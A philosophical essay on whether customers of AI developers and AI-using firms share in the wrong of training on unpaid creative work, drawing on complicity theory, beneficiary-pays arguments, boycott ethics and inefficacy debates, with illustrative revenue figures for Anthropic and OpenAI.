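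He could still say that he signed his contract before anyone imagined that his code would train a replacement, and that he had no real power to change its terms. He would be complaining that he was exploited within a deal he accepted, so Zwolinski's challenge applies, since he took the job and it was presumably better than his alternatives. The complaint is more serious if the employer later dismisses him because the model can do his work. A licence fee wouldn't answer it, because the fee would go to the employer. A union contract that gave him a share of the fee would answer his complaint about money, but his complaint about losing his job would require an agreement on how the employer may use AI.

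A programmer who writes open-source code in his spare time has already given strangers permission to reuse it, often on condition that they credit him. A developer that ignored this condition would wrong him in a way that money would not fully remedy. The technology writer Molly White advises people not to stop sharing their work in response, because tighter terms shut out those without the time or bargaining power to negotiate, while AI companies have trained on fully protected works anyway.

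The unpaid forum writer, who has spent ten years answering strangers' questions about plumbing, never expected money. She meant her posts for anyone to learn from, so the freedom to learn is a better defence here than in the other two cases. A chatbot that passes on her advice is, in a way, doing what she wanted. But she may resent that other people now sell it, as Reddit has done with its users' posts. McIntyre's gallery argument implies that the right to decide belonged to Reddit.

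Payment would help the forum contributor least. About 73 million people used Reddit each day in late 2023, and if the company had shared the $203 million from its early licensing contracts equally among them, each would have received less than $3. Someone who spends an afternoon advising a neighbour for free, then finds the neighbour has been selling the advice, is unlikely to feel better for being given a few dollars. The contributor might reasonably want a say in whether the forum sells her posts, or a guarantee that whatever companies build from them stays free to use. Her complaint is at least as much against the forum as against the AI developer.

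## Whether buying from an AI-using firm makes the buyer share in the wrong

Even if developers wrong the people whose work they use without asking or paying, someone who opens a chatbot subscription today took no part in that. Yet according to DataEthics.eu's *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright*, people become complicit by using these services, even when they do so only because an employer demands it.

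Philosophers have developed their theories of whether buyers share in a seller's wrong mostly by thinking about sweatshop clothes and factory-farmed meat. Those theories apply to AI only in part, because selling more shirts requires someone to sew more, while a developer can sell a finished model to another million people without copying any more pages to train it.

### Contributing to someone else's wrong

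The most detailed account of complicity comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They were thinking of aid workers who sometimes can't feed the hungry without also supplying a warlord. In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver is more than complicit in a bank robbery, because he belongs to the gang. A guard who knowingly sells the gang a floor plan is complicit. A neighbour who drinks with the robbers but gives them no help is less than complicit.

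Ordinary customers don't plan production with the firms they buy from, so they can't be members of the gang. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, allows an exception for a few very influential customers, such as buyers of haute couture. A bank that commissioned a model to its own specification might qualify, but its account holders would not.

Lepora and Goodin blame a contributor only if the act was voluntary and the person knew, or should have known, both that the other party was doing wrong and that the act would help. The amount of blame then depends on several things, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

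blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers the conditions about choice and knowledge. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, how often the person gave it and whether they could undo it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility and so bears no blame. Someone who subscribes to an image generator partly because he likes the thought of illustrators losing their jobs bears extra blame under the second half of the formula, however little he pays.

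Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, so the formula is only useful for comparing cases. It also shows why "complicit" is a weaker accusation than it sounds. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, stresses that being complicit means having a case to answer, and that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". A blind person who pays for a chatbot to describe photographs to her, for example, may have a very good answer.

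This is hard to apply to a large company, which would do the same thing without any particular customer. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, compares two sellers of dresses made by enslaved children. One is a man with a cart, who would notice a lost sale, and the other is a national chain, which would not. If only a buyer who makes a difference can be complicit, a shopper could avoid complicity by buying from the chain, which seems absurd.

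Katz solves this by separating contributing from making a difference. If a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it, no single vote was necessary, yet each of the four helped to pass it. The chain's customers likewise contribute to its business even when it has more of them than it needs. This seems right as an account of what "contributing" means, but it sets a low bar for complicity, because even a tiny contribution counts. It also leaves open how much one purchase can change.

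*Against Market Complicity* rejects the whole approach, arguing that trading with people doesn't make anyone responsible for decisions they had no power to make. The essay points out that a doctrine of market complicity would also make employers guilty when employees used employer-provided health insurance to end a pregnancy. That is a fair warning to anyone who likes the doctrine only when it supports their own causes. But the essay's principle is too broad to be a general rule. Katz describes a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man he has good reason to think is about to stab people. The shopkeeper doesn't control what the man does next, but he is still plainly to blame for the sale.

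### What a new purchase pays for

A payment made in December 2026 can't have helped a developer download books in 2021. Lepora and Goodin doubt that becoming involved with a wrong only after it is over, for example by pardoning it, makes someone complicit, because it contributes nothing to the wrong. So if buying from an AI developer makes the buyer complicit in training on work the developer hasn't paid for, it must be because the money helps fund more of that training.

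William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, denied that buying from a firm that uses AI makes the buyer share in the wrong. His blog post on the ethics of using generative models, *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), argued that investors and lenders kept the AI industry going and that its revenue was small by comparison. Many subscriptions lost money for AI companies, so a boycott might even help them.

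Customers' money would matter even if it covered only a small share of a developer's bills. Investors and lenders presumably cover the rest because they expect revenue from customers to repay them eventually, so a growing number of subscribers helps the developer raise money for its next model. Even a subscription sold at a loss may help it do so.

Whether a customer's money supports the same wrong depends on what the developer trains on next. A customer who refuses to fund "stolen work" may object to piracy or to training without the makers' consent. A company that now buys or licenses its books may have stopped pirating them, in which case new customers would not be paying for more piracy. But a company that buys a second-hand novel and scans it still doesn't have the author's consent to train on it.

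The four purchases from the start of the dispute differ enormously in how much they pay the developer. Some invented but plausible prices show the scale:

- A chatbot subscription at $20 a month brings the developer $240 a year.
- A game studio pays $100 a month for each of 30 programmers to use an LLM for two years, or $72,000. Spread over 500,000 copies, that is 14 cents a copy.
- A bank pays 50 cents for each conversation on its help desk. A customer who needs help twice a year accounts for $1.
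- A publisher's designer pays $30 a month for an image generator and makes 15 covers with it. Each cover costs $2, or a twentieth of a cent on each of 4,000 copies.

On these figures, the subscriber pays the developer about 1,700 times as much as the player does and 480,000 times as much as the reader does. If the aim is to stop funding unpaid training, someone who refuses novels with AI-generated covers but keeps a chatbot subscription has their priorities backwards.

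The buyer's closeness to the wrong matters as well as the money. The reader pays a publisher, which pays a developer, which may or may not spend the money on training. Lepora and Goodin give a contribution less weight the more choices other people still have to make before the wrong occurs. *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025) makes a similar point about tools that other companies build on open models such as Llama, since those tools are a step further from whatever Meta did.

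But the order changes if the firm wrongs its own staff. If a studio forces its artists to use an image generator, the studio is the wrongdoer and the player pays it directly, perhaps $40, of which only a few cents reach an AI developer. The player may then be more closely involved in the wrong than the chatbot subscriber, who has no dealings with the studio.

Users can also contribute without paying. Somebody who uses the free version of ChatGPT without opting out of training may supply material for the next model. Bowman, who mostly refuses to pay but uses models that his university provides, came to think the usage figures might also help companies attract investment. A person who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer gives the developer almost nothing. She resembles someone in Katz's discussion who takes a discarded dress from the bins behind the shop.

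### Joining in a shared project

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective act can be held responsible for it even if their own contributions made no difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. No single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, but each set out to take part in destroying the city, so Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together.

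Consumers rarely have the intention this account requires, although it would otherwise suit their case because it avoids the arithmetic. A subscriber who wants help with a cover letter doesn't subscribe in order to take part in building the next model, let alone in building it from other people's novels. Lawford-Smith and Katz both reject Kutz's account of buyers for roughly this reason. Another philosopher, David Schwartz, has argued that buyers do join a collective activity, since making and marketing clothes would be pointless without them. Katz answers that buyers can be indispensable to a plan as a group without sharing its goal.

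Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would drop the requirement of a shared intention and blame people who knowingly participate, whether or not they causally contribute. On this view, a chatbot subscriber who has read about the lawsuits could be to blame. So could a large part of the population, since more than a billion people use AI and many have heard the complaint. A principle that applies so widely needs a way to determine how much blame each person gets, and Lawson gives up the most obvious measure, which is how much they contributed.

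Kutz's original account fits some people around the industry, but not someone who just buys a novel. A publisher that announces a partnership with a developer to build a model from its authors' books has joined the project in his sense, and so has a volunteer who collects pirated books for a training set because he wants the model to exist.

Lawford-Smith has another way to connect buyers to a wrong that is already over. If a friend tells a story in which he insulted someone with a racist remark, and nobody objects, his listeners have overlooked the insult even though they could not have prevented it. Customers who know how a product was made and buy it without comment may be doing something similar. But they may be on a tight budget or busy with other causes, so Lawford-Smith treats this as a charge that buyers can rebut. It also applies only to people who know, which excuses the player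 who never learns that an LLM wrote part of the game. Subscribers can also object without cancelling, for example by writing to the developer to ask it to pay authors, and then they haven't overlooked the wrong.

### Benefiting from what has already happened

Even a person who contributed nothing may have gained from the wrong. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry imagine a man of 50 who discovers that his late father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. Another man missed out on a place and had a much worse life. The son did nothing wrong, but Goodin and Barry argue that he should use the value of what he gained to compensate the other man, although he has no special duty to pay for losses beyond that.

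This account fits AI better than the theories of complicity do, because it applies even though the copying is finished. In *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, Butt defends the same idea under the name "beneficiary pays" principle, which holds that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice even if they received its benefits involuntarily. Goodin and Barry think the beneficiary must give up the gain even if he can't identify his victim. In one version of the Harvard story, a fire has destroyed the waiting list, and the son knows only that he displaced one of 1,000 rejected applicants. A chatbot user who can't tell whose essays improved her cover letter is in much the same position.

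Her debt depends on how much she gained from the wrong. If paying for training data would have raised the price of her subscription from $20 a month to $23, the wrong has saved her $36 a year. But some defenders of the industry argue that licensing on such a scale is impossible and the chatbot could not have existed without unpaid training. If they are right, everything she gets from it above the price comes from the wrong, so the argument used to excuse the developer may make her debt much larger.

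She may also doubt that training was a wrong at all. Goodin and Barry suggest that a beneficiary who is unsure could give up a share of the gain equal to the probability that it came from a wrong. If she thinks the chances are even, she would owe $18 of the $36.

Under this principle, the subscriber owes a payment but need not stop buying. She could keep the subscription and give the money to a fund for struggling authors. That answer works less well in the second year, when she renews knowing about the wrong. Someone who keeps going back to a shop after learning that it sells stolen bicycles is no longer an innocent beneficiary, and Lawford-Smith cites an argument by Avia Pasternak that people who knowingly seek out such benefits may owe more than they gained. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, suggests that the duty varies with a person's intent in acquiring and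 using the benefit. On that view, the bank customer who dislikes the AI help desk and can't avoid its effect on his fees would owe less.

The debate over sweatshops offers a further argument for buying and then paying compensation. Ferguson and Ostmann, in *Sweatshops and Consumer Choices*, claim it is better to buy clothes made in sweatshops and compensate the workers than to buy identical clothes from high-income countries. Sweatshop workers need the sale because it pays their wages. An illustrator whose pictures trained an image generator gets nothing from another subscription, so the argument fails for her. But it applies to the novelist with the AI-generated cover, who earns a royalty on each copy. A reader who bought the novel and also bought a print from an illustrator would do more good for both of them than one who refused to buy the novel.

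Some philosophers go further and treat the benefit as exploitation. *Exploitation without Exchange* (Hartsock and Roark 2019) argues that consumers can exploit workers they have never dealt with, by enjoying benefits that come at those workers' expense. This would avoid the problem that most of the people whose work developers used never made a deal with anybody. But it would also replace a debt of $36 a year with a much graver accusation, and it is hard to believe that a reader who saved a few pence on a paperback deserves it.

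### The four purchases compared

| Purchase | Contribution to new unpaid training | Shared project | Benefit from past training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot subscription | Small, direct and repeated every month | No for Kutz; arguably yes for Lawson | Clear, since the model is the product |
| A novel with an AI-generated cover | Almost nothing | No for Kutz; doubtful for Lawson | At most a slightly lower price |
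| A game whose programmers used an LLM | A few cents | No, if the player doesn't know | Possibly a cheaper or earlier game |
| An account at a bank with an LLM help desk | About a dollar a year | No for Kutz; doubtful for Lawson | Possibly lower fees, possibly worse service |

On every account, the subscription is the most troubling of the four cases in the table. The accounts differ most over a case the table omits, a person who runs a free model at home. She contributes the least and may benefit as much as any subscriber. Someone who abstains to avoid funding developers has no objection to her use, while someone who thinks it wrong to profit from unpaid work should object to both her use and the subscriber's.

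None of the accounts gives a strong reason to refuse the novel, the game or the bank merely because the firm behind it used a model trained on unpaid work, but that doesn't make refusing them foolish. Katz thinks people also have reasons of integrity and respect to avoid even tiny contributions to a wrong they care about. Someone who campaigns for illustrators might feel that owning books with AI-generated covers conflicts with what she says in public. Katz describes ignoring such reasons as closer to giving offence than to committing a clear moral wrong, and accepts that other considerations can outweigh them. A parent on a low income may buy the other dress if the blameless one costs three times as much.

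### Whether the same rule would forbid ordinary shopping

A defender of AI can grant everything above and reply that the abstainer proves too much:

1. It is wrong to do business knowingly with a company that profits from unpaid work.
2. AI developers profit from unpaid work.
3. So it is wrong to do business with them.
4. But a great many other companies also profit from unpaid work.
5. So the rule in step 1 would condemn much of ordinary shopping.

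Step 4 is hard to dispute. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, estimated in 2017 that employers in ten large states paid 2.4 million workers less than the legal minimum wage, underpaying them by about $8 billion a year. These low-paid workers lost an average of about $3,300 each per year, while Anthropic's settlement came to a one-time sum of roughly $3,100 per work. Companies cheat their customers too. It would be odd to leave a bank over its AI help desk and move to Wells Fargo, which paid $3 billion in 2020 over accounts that its staff had opened without customers' permission.

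De Fine Licht raises a similar objection to universities banning generative AI. He considers the complaint that AI companies use workers in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour, to sort through disturbing material. He thinks the same reasoning covers scraped data. A university that bans AI for this reason would also have to ban computers, because making them involves mines with terrible conditions. No university could function without computers, so de Fine Licht concludes that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

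One response is to accept that most shopping involves some wrong. On this view, critics of AI images and critics of sweatshops are both right, and one wrong doesn't excuse another. This answers people who mention wage theft only to change the subject from illustrators. But it doesn't help a customer choose what to refuse, since most purchases are wrong in some way.

A better answer is to weaken step 1. Involvement in a wrong may count against a purchase without ruling it out, and how much it counts can depend on how bad the wrong is, how easily the buyer can do without the product, and whether refusing might help. A university can't teach engineering without computers, but it could manage without an image generator. De Fine Licht's comparison therefore refutes an absolute rule but not a moderate one.

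The moderate rule can still be awkward for the people who rely on it. If only the gravity of the wrong mattered, most customers should boycott companies that underpay cleaners or buy cobalt from dangerous mines before they boycott those that use AI-generated book covers. AI moves up the list when it is easy to refuse. Cancelling a subscription to a picture generator takes a minute, and many people would barely miss it. A translator whose clients expect her to use an LLM has a weaker obligation under the same rule, because giving it up would be much harder for her.

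People are not hypocrites just because they don't act against every injustice. Lawford-Smith uses the term "moral triage" for the choice people face when they can't attend to every injustice, and suggests that someone who puts all her effort into climate change may have an excuse for buying sweatshop clothes. A person who refuses AI and neglects other causes could offer the same excuse. It is fair to call her a hypocrite if she condemns her friends for buying a novel with an AI-generated cover and makes no allowance for their reasons, but expects them to make allowances for hers.

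Bowman's argument shows how much trouble a stricter rule can cause. He complains that people argue about the ethics of AI without stating their principles, so he states his own. He holds that any action that causes harm is unethical, however small the harm, and that nobody can weigh one harm against another. He also holds that people are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee, and that when every option causes harm, none of them is unethical.

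Bowman then considers the usual objections. He rejects the one about intellectual property because breaking copyright isn't the same as harming someone, and the one about jobs because one person's use of a chatbot probably doesn't put anyone out of work. He accepts only the argument that the AI industry takes power from workers and gives it to the owners of capital, so people should not do anything that makes the industry more powerful. He thinks publicity and uncritical enthusiasm do that, but using a model, or even paying for one, does not. He still boycotts the industry, mainly because refusing can start conversations and change minds, though he has spent $10 on experiments.

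Bowman's reasoning is careful, so it is easy to see what follows if a premise fails. If customers' payments do support the industry, his principles make every subscription wrong. They seem to make buying the game wrong too, because a harm of 14 cents is still a harm and he has ruled out treating it as a smaller one. His allowance for what people can foresee would excuse a player who knew nothing, but not one who had read the credits. A customer who wants to cancel the chatbot and keep the bank account needs a theory in which some contributions count for less than others.

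De Fine Licht's other main argument is that a single university's decision has almost no effect on how developers treat workers. But he also argues that universities could put real pressure on developers by acting together, because the companies want them as customers and recruit from their students, and that universities plausibly have a duty to work against exploitation. This is quite a good argument for an organised boycott, though it gives one university little reason to ban ChatGPT on its own.

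### Whether boycotters punish without authority

In 2012 the philosopher Waheed Hussain raised a different objection, that customers who use their spending to change how companies behave exercise power over other people without being elected. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* introduces his worry by asking whether people who may press companies to treat animals better may also press pharmacies over contraception. The same question arises for someone who approves of boycotting a games studio until it stops using AI but would object to a boycott of pharmacies that sell the morning-after pill.

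Hussain accepted such campaigns if they met six conditions, which Fink and Schubert describe in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. A campaign must not deprive anyone of basic liberties, it must pursue a reasonable idea of the common good, and it must address an issue that legislators have not already dealt with. Its organisers must deliberate and be properly representative, they must produce arguments that could support a future law, and they should try to put the issue before the public and, if necessary, the legislature.

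A boycott over AI training could meet most of these conditions. A union that debated its demands and held a vote would be more representative than one person campaigning online, although it would represent workers and not the public. The condition about legislators is harder to meet. European law already allows companies to mine works whose owners have not opted out, so a European boycott of a developer that respected every opt-out would be an attempt to use consumer pressure to get what its supporters had failed to get through legislation. The condition is easier to meet in the United States, where the courts are still deciding what existing law allows.

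Fink and Schubert think Hussain's position is incoherent. He exempts people who shop only for price and quality from his conditions, so a customer who broke them could escape blame by ceasing to care about anyone else. Price-driven shopping also changes society, often far more than boycotts do. Illustrators have reason to agree, because a thousand clients who replace them with an image generator to save money can transform the trade without deliberating with anybody, while Hussain's conditions would restrain only the clients who refused to make the switch. His defence is that ordinary shopping makes some people better off and nobody worse off, but an illustrator who has lost half her commissions would dispute that.

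That criticism succeeds against the special treatment of selfish shoppers, but it doesn't show that boycotters may do as they like. Linda Radzik, who treats boycotts as a way for private citizens to enforce justice, argues in *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017) that whether a boycott is justified depends partly on whether the boycotters are avoiding complicity, protesting or punishing. No company has a right to anyone's custom, so a reader who quietly buys a different novel doesn't need evidence that would satisfy a court. A campaign that names an author as a user of AI and urges everyone to shun her books is punishing her. It ought to have good evidence, keep the penalty in proportion to the offence, and target the right person, which means not punishing the author for an AI-generated cover that the publisher chose.

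According to civilresistance.info, a site that catalogues writing on protest, Valentin Beck regards consumer boycotts as legitimate and potentially effective, and he too asks campaigners to keep them proportionate, as well as transparent.

Fink and Schubert note that Hussain limited his objection to people who buy or refuse to buy in order to change what others do, and that he excluded those who abstain only to avoid sharing in a wrong.

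### When a refusal is coherent

A person who abstains has to be able to say what wrong she wants no part in, whether it is piracy, training without consent or the way a firm treats its own staff, and how buying would involve her in it. If her reason is that she would be funding more of the same, she should expect to start buying again once the developer changes its practices, and she should worry much more about AI subscriptions than about books with AI-generated covers. If her reason is that she would be profiting from a past wrong, then free models are no better than paid ones, and she should think about repaying what she has already gained. Either way, she should treat similar purchases alike, unless one would be much harder for her to give up. She doesn't need a union to ask her to abstain, others to join her or any prospect of success.

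The requirements for a boycott organiser are almost the opposite of those for an abstainer. The organiser need not settle whether customers are complicit. The organiser may also choose one firm among many equally bad ones, or even pass over a worse firm, because this one is more likely to give way, a choice that would be hard to understand in an abstainer. But the organiser must have evidence fit for a public accusation, aim it at people who can meet the demand, be open about the reasons, and think the pressure has some chance of working. The organiser should also be ready for opponents to use the same method.

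The two kinds of refusal can lead to different purchases once a firm changes its practice. Suppose a publisher agrees to a boycott's demand that it hire illustrators for all future covers. A customer who joined the boycott should now go back to buying its books, including last year's novel with the generated cover. A customer who abstained because she didn't want to own pictures made from unpaid work can buy the new books and still refuse that novel.

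## What one customer's refusal can change

Suppose a reader decides not to buy a novel because an image generator made its cover. The publisher sells several thousand copies anyway, and nobody there notices the missing sale. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether refusals like this are pointless, mostly in the case of factory-farmed chicken, and much of what they found applies to AI.

### The sale that tips the order

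Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th sale prompts a new order, and a farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering that order. Her expected effect, meaning the size of the possible result multiplied by its probability, is one chicken:

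expected effect = 1/N × N = 1

N cancels out, so on this argument it doesn't matter whether the seller responds to every 25 sales or every 25,000. Alastair Norcross, another philosopher, had made the argument in 2004 for the whole American poultry industry. He supposed that the industry reacted only when 10,000 people gave up chicken, and then bred 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each of those people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds. That works out to an average of 25 birds a year, which is what Norcross assumed the average person ate.

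But the reader who refuses the novel wants the publisher to hire illustrators, not particularly to print fewer copies, and the size of that policy change doesn't grow with N. Suppose the publisher would return to human-made covers if it lost 10,000 sales to a campaign, and illustrators would then earn $100,000 more a year. If the campaign could reduce sales by anything from zero to 20,000, with every total equally likely, her refusal has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being decisive, so it is worth an expected $5 a year to illustrators. If the publisher would change its policy only after losing 100,000 sales, and the campaign could reduce sales by up to 200,000, her refusal would be worth only 50 cents a year.

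The argument also doesn't show that the firm's response will be good. A vegetarian wants farms to raise fewer chickens, but a publisher that sells fewer novels may cut its art budget or drop the author, which would hurt people the refusal was supposed to help.

### Slack between the customer and the decision

Kagan's argument is weak where it assumes that one refusal in N will be decisive. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next, so the 18,001st sale would lead to 5,000 more shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase, and so should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But after years of steady sales,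 the chance that a given purchase will be the 18,001st is far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Real supply chains have slack too, such as supermarket meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food. Budolfson thinks the reliability of this slack matters more than its size. A voter whose candidate is sure to win by a wide margin has almost no chance of deciding the election, however many people vote. Similarly, if campaigns like the reader's have always reduced publishers' sales by 200 to 600, she can't reasonably give hers a 1 in 20,000 chance of reducing them by exactly 10,000.

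McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that shoppers seldom know how close their shop is to its next order, even if they know that some meat goes to waste. An unsold chicken also stays in stock and slightly delays a later order, unlike a vote, which can't count towards the next election. They estimate a real threshold from the output of an average large chicken grower, 329,000 birds a year. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay a delivery by one day, the threshold is about 900 birds, and a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of crossing it.

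Their reply depends on how farming works. Many chicken growers are in debt and earn very little, so a small drop in demand can push one of them out of business. AI developers can absorb much larger losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Anthropic has also committed to paying Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, so it couldn't quickly cut back even if it wanted to. A few lost subscriptions are very unlikely to change what it trains next. A small game studio that must sell 50,000 copies to afford its next game is in a position much closer to the chicken grower's. A customer's refusal is therefore most likely to change something at a firm with little money to spare.

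The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) discusses how many people would have to change their behaviour to use up Budolfson's slack. If the slack can absorb one refusal, it may also absorb a few thousand, in which case the inefficacy objection applies to a small organised campaign as much as to one person.

### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, accepts that one person's chance of tipping the result can be negligible, but denies that this makes the act useless. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of people who voted for Hillary Clinton. Many of them thought of their votes as a small step towards electing her, without imagining that one vote would decide the election. Nefsky thinks they were right, because an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same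 without it.

Nefsky argued in a 2017 paper that, roughly, an act can help bring about an outcome if that outcome is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. Another refusal can therefore help while a publisher is still deciding whether to give in to a campaign, but it is superfluous once the publisher has signed an agreement with illustrators. A reader who quietly avoids AI covers when nobody is campaigning also has a weak claim to be helping, because no change of policy is likely.

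The resulting duty allows exceptions. Nefsky argues that people should avoid flying or driving enough of the time but need not do so every time they could, and that asking whether one particular trip was wrong is usually a mistake. By the same standard, a supporter of the campaign could skip most novels with AI-generated covers and still buy the one by her favourite author.

Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, questions whether Nefsky's account solves the problem. If illustrators will be exactly as well off whether or not the reader buys the book, it is hard to see what her help adds for them. The account explains why everyone who joined a successful boycott can take some credit for it, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up a book when the boycott will almost certainly turn out the same either way.

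### When other customers buy more

A lost sale doesn't always stay lost. If enough people stop buying chicken, its price falls and other people buy more of it. Economists estimate the net effect from elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity that customers buy changes when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the same measure for the quantity that producers sell. Demand elasticity is normally negative, because people buy less when the price rises, so the formula uses its absolute value, the number without the minus sign. For each unit by which demand falls:

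fall in quantity sold = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

Suppose farmers sell a million chickens a week, with a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of −0.4. (These figures are made up but plausible.) If people who used to buy 10,000 a week, or 1 per cent, stop buying them, the price falls by 1 per cent. At the lower price, farmers sell 6,000 fewer chickens and the remaining customers buy 4,000 more. Together these changes account for the 10,000 chickens refused. Each chicken refused therefore reduces the number sold by 0.6, which matches the formula's result, 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

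The effect grows with time, as farmers who can't cover their costs leave the business. If the supply elasticity rose to 20, production would fall by 0.98 chickens for each one refused. McMullen and Halteman expect something like this in the long run.

A chatbot subscription is different because the developer sets a fixed price. When one subscriber cancels, the price stays at $20 a month, so there is no lower price to attract someone else. The developer will sell as many subscriptions at that price as people want, which is equivalent to an infinitely elastic supply. The number sold therefore falls by one.

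Cancelling a subscription reduces the developer's income, but it doesn't spare authors in the way that a lost sale spares a chicken, because the developer has already trained the model on their work. It reduces further training on unpaid work only if the developer then decides to do less of it.

Prices don't always stay fixed, either. Studios often discount a game that sells badly, and bargain hunters then buy some of the copies that boycotters refused. Similarly, when an AI developer has more demand than its chips can serve, it can sell the capacity freed by a cancelled account to somebody else. Supply is then almost inelastic, as it is for a farmer who has brought the whole harvest to market, and the refusal changes little except who gets the product.

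### Money withheld from the developer and from the firm

A subscriber who cancels withholds $240 a year from the developer, but the developer also saves the cost of running the model for that person. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent 48 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that spending rose and fell with use, losing an average $240 of business would leave the company about $125 worse off. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the spending presumably goes to training new models, which costs the same however many people subscribe.

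Refusing a game affects the AI developer much less than cancelling a subscription does. If a studio spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on AI tools, a $40 game accounts for 20 cents of that spending, so it would take 1,200 refused games to match one cancelled subscription. Even 20 cents overstates the loss, since the studio has usually paid for the tools before the game goes on sale. The studio loses most of the $40, or $28 if the online store keeps 30 per cent.

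| Refusal | Withheld from the studio | Withheld from the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| One subscription, for a year | Nothing | $240 |
| One $40 game | $28 | At most 20 cents |
| 100,000 subscriptions, for a year | Nothing | $24 million |
| 100,000 copies of the game | $2.8 million | At most $20,000 |

A boycott of AI-using firms therefore puts pressure on those firms but has little effect on the developers. That is a drawback only if the complaint is against the developers, and the figures are fairly encouraging for someone who wants the studio to hire artists. If the AI tools save the studio $1 million in wages on a game that would otherwise sell 500,000 copies, about 36,000 refusals, or 7 per cent of sales, would cost it more than it saved. This gives a rough estimate of N for that studio, but only if the managers know why sales fell, because they have no reason to stop using AI if they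 blame the reviews.

If the studio did give up its AI tools, the AI developer would lose the $100,000 that the studio spent on them for this game. About 417 people could have the same effect by cancelling their subscriptions for a year.

### How much developers depend on consumers

The $24 million a year from 100,000 cancelled subscriptions would be a small loss for a leading developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Rounded to $17 billion, that is an annual rate of $68 billion. The lost subscriptions would be about 0.035 per cent of that, or roughly three hours' revenue. Quarterly revenue had also risen by about $5.2 billion since the previous quarter, so a boycott costing the company $6 million a quarter would hardly show in its accounts.

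The effect on OpenAI would be only slightly larger. Its revenue passed $10 billion in the same quarter and reached an annual rate of about $50 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The same 100,000 cancellations would cut that annual rate by 0.05 per cent. But OpenAI also made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, and a company that relies on investors may worry more about a visible fall in subscribers than about the lost revenue.

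Businesses now provide most of both companies' revenue. At the start of 2026, OpenAI earned about 60 per cent of its revenue from consumers and 40 per cent from businesses. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than the company had forecast. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, adds that consumer revenue grew by 20 per cent in July and business revenue by 32 per cent. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the business share at over half, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

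Anthropic depends on consumers even less. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (June 2026) put business revenue at 80 per cent of the company's total. Anthropic also has relatively few consumers to lose, at least in the United States. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4 per cent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Google's Gemini.

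If consumers still account for about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, they bring in some $13.6 billion a year. 5.7 million people would have to cancel $20-a-month plans to cut that by a tenth, and the company would still keep 98 per cent of its total revenue. At OpenAI, where consumers bring in at most $25 billion a year, a cut of a tenth could require about 10 million people to cancel. Consumers alone could embarrass either company, but an enormous number would have to leave to do it serious financial harm.

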